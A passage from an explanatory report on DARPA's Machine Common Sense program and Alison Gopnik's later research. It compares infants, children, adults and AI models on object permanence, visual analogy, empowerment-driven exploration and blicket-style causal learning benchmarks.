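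The program's tests also leave out walking. The list of concepts that Moore, Oakes and colleagues published in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* includes avoiding dangerous places and using the physics of an environment to get a reward, but not balance or gait. RMA is not evidence that Berkeley's software had reached the infant milestones DARPA chose as its target, though adapting to new ground may belong in a broad definition of common sense. Shrobe told C4ISRNET that it was "tricky to really measure how much the systems understand".

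### Turning a baby experiment into a software test

A separate team, led by Victoria Romero of the defense contractor CACI, was responsible for measuring that. Its consultants were three developmental psychologists: David Moore of Pitzer College, Lisa Oakes of the University of California, Davis, and Koleen McCrink of Barnard College. Pitzer College's *David Moore CV* lists their grant at just under $2 million, from 2019 to 2024.

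*IntPhys* (2018, later updated) says that the program's first evaluation was to be IntPhys 2019, a set of videos showing possible and impossible events. A system had to score each video for plausibility, and a leaderboard showed the results. Moore and colleagues wanted to know why a system failed as well as how often. They named their own tests PIAGET, an acronym that recalls Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who made object permanence famous.

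In their object permanence test, the software watches an object move through a simulated room, where a screen may hide it, and signals whether the scene is plausible. The scenes vary in three ways. The object behaves normally, disappears from where it should be, or appears where it should not. It slides straight across the room, slides while moving nearer or farther away, or flies in from off-screen. It is an object that teams could use in training, a familiar shape in a new size, or a new shape. These options combine to give 27 kinds of scene. The team produced 50 sets, or 1,350 videos if each set contains one scene of each kind.

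The combinations make it harder to pass the test with a shortcut. Software that has memorized the training objects should do worse on new shapes. Walls, floors and screens stay the same within a set, so a system can't use them to tell which scenes are impossible. Teams could train their systems on any data they liked, but the scene generator they received produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes and movements in the test.

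The evaluators also used scenes in which very little happened, to measure how often a system answered "plausible" by default. Such checks matter because two-thirds of the 27 kinds of scene contain a violation, so a system that called everything implausible would score 67 percent without understanding anything. Moore and colleagues found that every system they evaluated was more likely to reject a plausible scene than to accept an implausible one.

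In a related test, an object passes behind two screens, and in the impossible version it never appears in the gap between them. On plausible scenes, the systems did better on average when nothing hid the object. They also did better with objects moving in a straight line than with thrown ones, and some systems handled unfamiliar objects better than others.

Moore and colleagues published these general patterns but no scores for named teams. No Berkeley scores for objects, agents or places appear to be public elsewhere, so outsiders cannot check whether Berkeley met DARPA's yearly targets.

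By 2022 the evaluators had eight tests based on surprise and were moving to tests in which the software had to act. In one of these, the software sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and has to go to the correct side. It is useful to test both surprise and action because babies' looking and toddlers' actions can lead to different conclusions. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a barrier, yet two-year-olds who reach for a fallen object often search as if the barrier were not there. Software could pass the screen test without object permanence by heading for the place where it last saw the reward. Shrobe was therefore too generous when he told Popular Science that if a system went behind the screen to find an object, one could assume it had object permanence.

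### Babies against neural networks

Researchers at New York University published scores for infants and software on the same tests. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks about what people expect others to do. The study came from outside Berkeley, but DARPA partly funded it through MCS, and Moore and colleagues described the benchmark's creators as one of the program's evaluation teams.

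The main experiment collected 288 responses from 58 infants aged about 11 months, who watched simple shapes move around a grid on a screen at home. Each task had eight videos to establish how a shape behaved, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. The infants clearly succeeded on two tasks. In one, a shape kept going to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the old location, where the other object now was (p = .049). In the other, a shape went around obstacles to reach its goal, and the infants looked longer when it took the same detour after the obstacles had moved or disappeared (p = .008). The first result is barely below the usual .05 threshold, but a smaller experiment had also found both effects.

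The infants showed no reliable preference on the other four tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggested that babies could not understand one of these tasks, which involved a key, because they had never used that kind of key.

The team compared the infants with three neural networks. Two predicted a shape's next move and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The largest prediction error served as the measure of surprise. All three had trained on thousands of videos of ordinary behavior. None expected the shape to stay with its chosen object, and one expected it to return to the old location. They did expect a shape to drop a detour it no longer needed, even more strongly than the infants did, but not if the shape had earlier taken detours for no reason. Stojnić and colleagues credited infants with expecting efficiency in that case too, but the evidence is weak, since the infants' looking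 times on that task did not differ reliably (p = .119).

The three networks scored between 0.30 and 0.49 on a measure of distance from the infants' results, where lower is better. A hypothetical model that was never surprised scored 0.14. The networks were clearly a poor match for the babies, but the babies' average preferences were also small, which is why a model with no expectations could come close to them.

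The networks used a 2018 design, and Gandhi and colleagues had first tested them on the benchmark in 2021, so the results are a poor guide to later systems. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (August 2022) had already presented a solution that used an explicit probabilistic model of agents. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) similarly concluded from another MCS test that software needs some representation of how agents plan, but left open whether programmers should build it in or the software should learn it.

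### Moore looks back

Moore gave what he called a "post-mortem evaluation" of MCS in a 2024 talk at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which had fielded two of the program's web-reading teams. In the abstract for *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, he promised to discuss weaknesses in AI that the program had exposed and argued that the experimental methods of behavioral science had distinctive value for testing AI. The abstract gave no scores.

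He returned to the subject in April 2025 on the Stanford podcast Human Centered. According to the summary of the episode, *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), generative AI still lacked a baby's ability to generalize to new situations without words or extra training. Results from IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark that succeeded the program's first test, supported this view for objects. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reported that video models often did no better than chance on the benchmark's complex scenes, while people scored close to the maximum. In October 2026, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined whether a general video model can learn by itself that hidden objects continue to exist.

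## Gopnik's AI research after the DARPA grant, 2023 to 2026

Berkeley's DARPA award ended in September 2023, but by then Gopnik had other funding for the same kind of research. From 2022 to 2025 she was a co-principal investigator on Self-Learning Perception Through Real-World Interaction, a university project funded by the US Office of Naval Research. A 2023 award from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, supported work on causally guided exploration in children and AI. CIFAR lists her as a fellow and an advisor, and one of her two programs there, Learning in Machines & Brains, covers AI.

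Meta and Google also contributed through joint research programs with BAIR. Some of the later work probably began with DARPA's money, because *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) still listed MCS among its funders more than two years after the Berkeley award ended.

### A teapot instead of a compass

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, a psychologist at Berkeley, worked with Kosoy and Gopnik to test whether people and language models can find new uses for familiar objects. They described everyday objects to 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. In one kind of question, they asked which object goes best with another. For a compass used to draw circles, the obvious answer is a ruler. In the other kind, they asked how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. Only the teapot works, because one can trace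 around its bottom.

Children chose the associated object 88 percent of the time and adults 84 percent. On the questions about new uses, children were right 85 percent of the time and adults 95 percent. Five language models scored between 59 and 83 percent on associations, but between 8 and 75 percent on new uses. Guessing among three objects would give about 33 percent, so the worst model must have tended to choose a wrong object, presumably the associated one. The best model was only ten points behind the children on new uses, though, and all five models date from 2023 or earlier.

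### Visual analogies

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), short for "kid-inspired visual analogies", tested a related ability, taking a rule from one picture and applying it to another. Gopnik's group built the test with the group of Kate Saenko, a computer vision researcher at Boston University. Each item shows a toy or household object before and after a change in color, size or number, or a rotation or reflection. Test-takers answer three questions: what kind of change it was, exactly how the object changed, and which of three pictures shows the same change applied to a new object. Guessing gets the first question right 25 percent of the time and the other two 33 percent.

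The standard version has 1,400 items. The team gave ten items to each of 42 children aged three to five and divided the full set among 250 adults. Adults were nearly perfect, and the children did well above chance on all three questions. The four models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Most could identify the kind of change, and three beat the children at recognizing rotations and color changes. The models did worse at describing exactly how the object had changed, and worse still at choosing the new picture. The best model, o1, did worse than the children on number and reflection. Telling the models the correct rule did not solve the problem.

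The first two questions helped the children by directing their attention to what had changed, and the team excluded anyone who failed a practice item three times. Another 20 children, who got only the final question for the harder kinds of change, did worse. None of the ten children who tried a more difficult version of KiVA scored above chance.

Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, published newer scores on 700 KiVA items:

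| Model | Kind of change | How it changed | New picture | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% |

Two of the three models followed the original pattern, but Gemini was better at choosing the picture than at describing the change, so not all models trained on text and images decline from description to application. Das and colleagues also added a step that identified the rule and gave it to the model as a hint, which raised Claude's score on the last question to 57.0 percent. The models had three attempts at each question and may have seen KiVA in training, because it is public. All three date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures do not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

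A much smaller system has already scored 100 percent on KiVA's standard items. *The Third Perception Test Challenge*, by Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition that included KiVA as a guest track. The system was the second-place entry, which jsalvasoler (2025) describes in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*. It has only 22.7 million adjustable values. It turns each before-and-after pair into a list of 512 numbers, then picks the answer whose list is most similar to the example's. Its overall score was 95.9 percent, including harder items that combined two changes. But it had trained on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all of them generated with KiVA's code, whereas the children had one practice item, about a different kind of change.

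### Empowerment

Gopnik was also looking for a better account of why children explore. The curious agents of 2017 earned rewards for what they could not predict. Empowerment is a reward for control, defined as how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Daniel Polani and colleagues proposed it in 2005. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a formula equivalent to this one for the empowerment of an agent in state s:

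E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′|a,s) log₂ [p(s′|a,s) / p(s′|s)]

The sum runs over every action a and every next state s′. The agent chooses each action with probability p(a), and p(s′|a,s) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The term p(s′|s) is the probability of s′ averaged over the agent's actions. The sum is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, the number of bits the action provides about the outcome. Empowerment is the highest value of this sum the agent could reach by changing how often it takes each action.

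A reliable light switch with two positions gives 1 bit, and a dimmer with eight reliable levels gives 3. A dimmer that jumps to a random level however far someone turns it gives 0. The remote control with random channels gives just 1 bit, however many channels there are, because pressing the button controls only whether the channel changes.

Gopnik thinks empowerment could connect Bayesian causal learning with RL. A Bayesian learner usually faces far too many possible causal models to search, and the theory explains little about how the learner decides what to try. An RL agent learns what to do, but it can collect its rewards without learning why its actions work. Yiu and colleagues start from the philosophical view that X causes Y if changing X by an intervention would change Y. On that view, an agent looking for actions that reliably make a difference is looking for causes, and one that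 learns more about causes will gain more control. The agent can start with whatever its own actions affect, without a list of hypotheses or built-in knowledge of which causes exist.

Babies seem to enjoy control. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier used a ribbon to connect infants' feet to a mobile, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make it move. In similar experiments, infants kept going after they had mostly stopped looking at what they were controlling. A 2023 study found that infants alternated between kicking and lying still. Lying still reduces the movement but shows how much difference the kicks make. Toddlers also learn more readily from actions than from events. When two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light, they did the same. When the car moved on its own, they looked toward the light but did not try to turn it on.

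Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics of causal models and reinforcement learning (RL) has not yet been unified. In standard causal models, interventions come from outside the model, whereas a child's beliefs help determine which experiment to try next. RL agents usually cannot build a causal model from their actions. Some causes are also beyond anyone's control, such as the moon, which causes the tides. Yiu and colleagues reply that one can at least conceive of moving the moon. That may be enough to define causation, but an agent cannot earn a reward for moving something it can only imagine moving. Empowerment looks more promising as an account of how causal learning starts than of how people reach theories like the moon's effect on the tides.

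### Do people seek empowerment?

Lidayan and colleagues looked for empowerment in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The team included Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher in RL and robotics, and Gopnik, whom the paper lists under both BAIR and psychology. The Navy project funded part of the work. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to 12. All played for up to 20 minutes without being told of any goal. The software agents played for a million steps. Some earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar or varied situations, and others for the game's own achievements.

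Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure, and agents needed more than 100 times as many moves to reach similar performance. Most of the people had played video games before, which probably explains some of the difference. Children did less well, and one of the two kinds of agent with intrinsic rewards reached higher empowerment than they did.

People who achieved more in the game tended to have higher empowerment and higher entropy, a measure of how varied their situations had been. A measure of information gain was not related to achievement. Entropy rose quickly and leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so the team suggested rewarding agents for variety first and control later.

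The correlations are weak evidence about what motivated the players. Lidayan and colleagues defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a new tool created a new situation and could raise entropy automatically. They calculated empowerment from the actions each player had tried and treated untried actions as giving no control. Players who got further would therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whatever their motives.

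Yiu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three imaginary machines turn stars into stars of other sizes. On the first machine, larger slots produced larger stars. The second always produced the same size, and the third produced sizes at random. By the formula, the first machine gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of control over size. The other two give none, because the choice of slot makes no difference.

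The participants then had to make an extra-small star using a new slot on one of the machines. Forty-six percent of children and 81 percent of adults chose the correct slot, which was on the first machine, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 percent of children and 75 percent of adults picked the first.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines themselves. One let them control a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked for an extra-large star, 45.5 percent of children and 63 percent of adults chose the right one of eight slots. The results for an extra-bright star were similar.

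These results show that many children can tell control from random variation and use it to get what they want. But anyone trying to make a small star should choose the machine that can reliably make one, whether or not they find control rewarding in itself. The question closest to Gopnik's theory was which machine participants would keep to play with. Fifty-nine percent of adults still chose the first machine, but only 31 percent of children did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly. The children may have wanted surprise as much as control, which would fit the older curiosity rewards better than empowerment.

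### Blickets and new environments, 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved a great deal at the blicket task since GPT-3 and PaLM were tested on it in 2022. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests. The models usually worked out disjunctive rules but had trouble with conjunctive ones, as adults had in earlier experiments.

Samiei and colleagues, including Gopnik, followed this up in June 2026 with 306 adults and six models. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. A third of the adults chose their own tests on four objects. The table shows how often they and the models got both the rule and the exact set of nexioms right:

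| Learner | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and on the conjunctive problems it solved, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults did (10.4 versus 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasized that models still lagged behind the best people on conjunctive rules. But they defined the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

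Neither GPT-5 nor the adults came close to the minimum number of tests. With four objects, there are 26 possible machines that behave differently, 15 disjunctive and 11 conjunctive. If all 26 are equally likely, identifying the machine with yes-or-no tests takes at least 4.7 tests on average. The adults learned that there were only two possible rules only after they had finished testing, so, like the children in 2022, they may have been checking other ideas.

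The other adults did not control which test results they saw. In the conjunctive condition, 69 percent of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched somebody else's tests. People who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's did worst, at 12 percent, so choosing a test seems to help only when the learner sees its result.

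The new results complicate a contrast Gopnik has often drawn between children and adults. In Carroll's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a podcast interview, she compared childhood to simulated annealing, a computer search that begins with large random jumps and gradually settles into small improvements. She said four-year-olds were better than college students at finding unlikely solutions. The results suggest that adults' trouble with conjunctive rules came partly from having to watch instead of choosing their own tests. The study included no children, so it cannot show whether adults who choose their own tests do as well as four-year-olds.

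Other researchers have since made the task harder or used it to study particular errors. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a version with five objects and a limit of 75 steps. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses blickets to measure confirmation bias by comparing how often a model chooses tests that fit its current hypothesis with how often it chooses ones that do not.

ARC-AGI-3, like the Berkeley tests, requires a system to explore unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The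 claim that large models cannot explore new environments effectively is therefore no longer plausible. However, the test measures success at a task, not whether a system would explore with nothing to gain.

### Large models as cultural technologies

Gopnik sees large models as cultural technologies, tools like writing and print for passing on what people already know. At a 2023 talk co-sponsored by BAIR, she contrasted this transmission with children's active exploration, UC Tech News reported. A model that pairs the ruler with the compass but overlooks the teapot fits her description. In *AI Papers*, Gopnik lists a 2025 *Science* article on the same theme, written with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. In December 2025, Yiu and colleagues wrote that language models had "very limited causal inference and learning capacities", and that what they had came from patterns in text and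 pictures made by people who understood causes. Six months later, Gopnik co-authored a paper with GPT-5's nexiom results, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that these capacities are very limited, at least for small problems. The capacities could still come from patterns in human-made material, since people have written a great deal about how to run an experiment.
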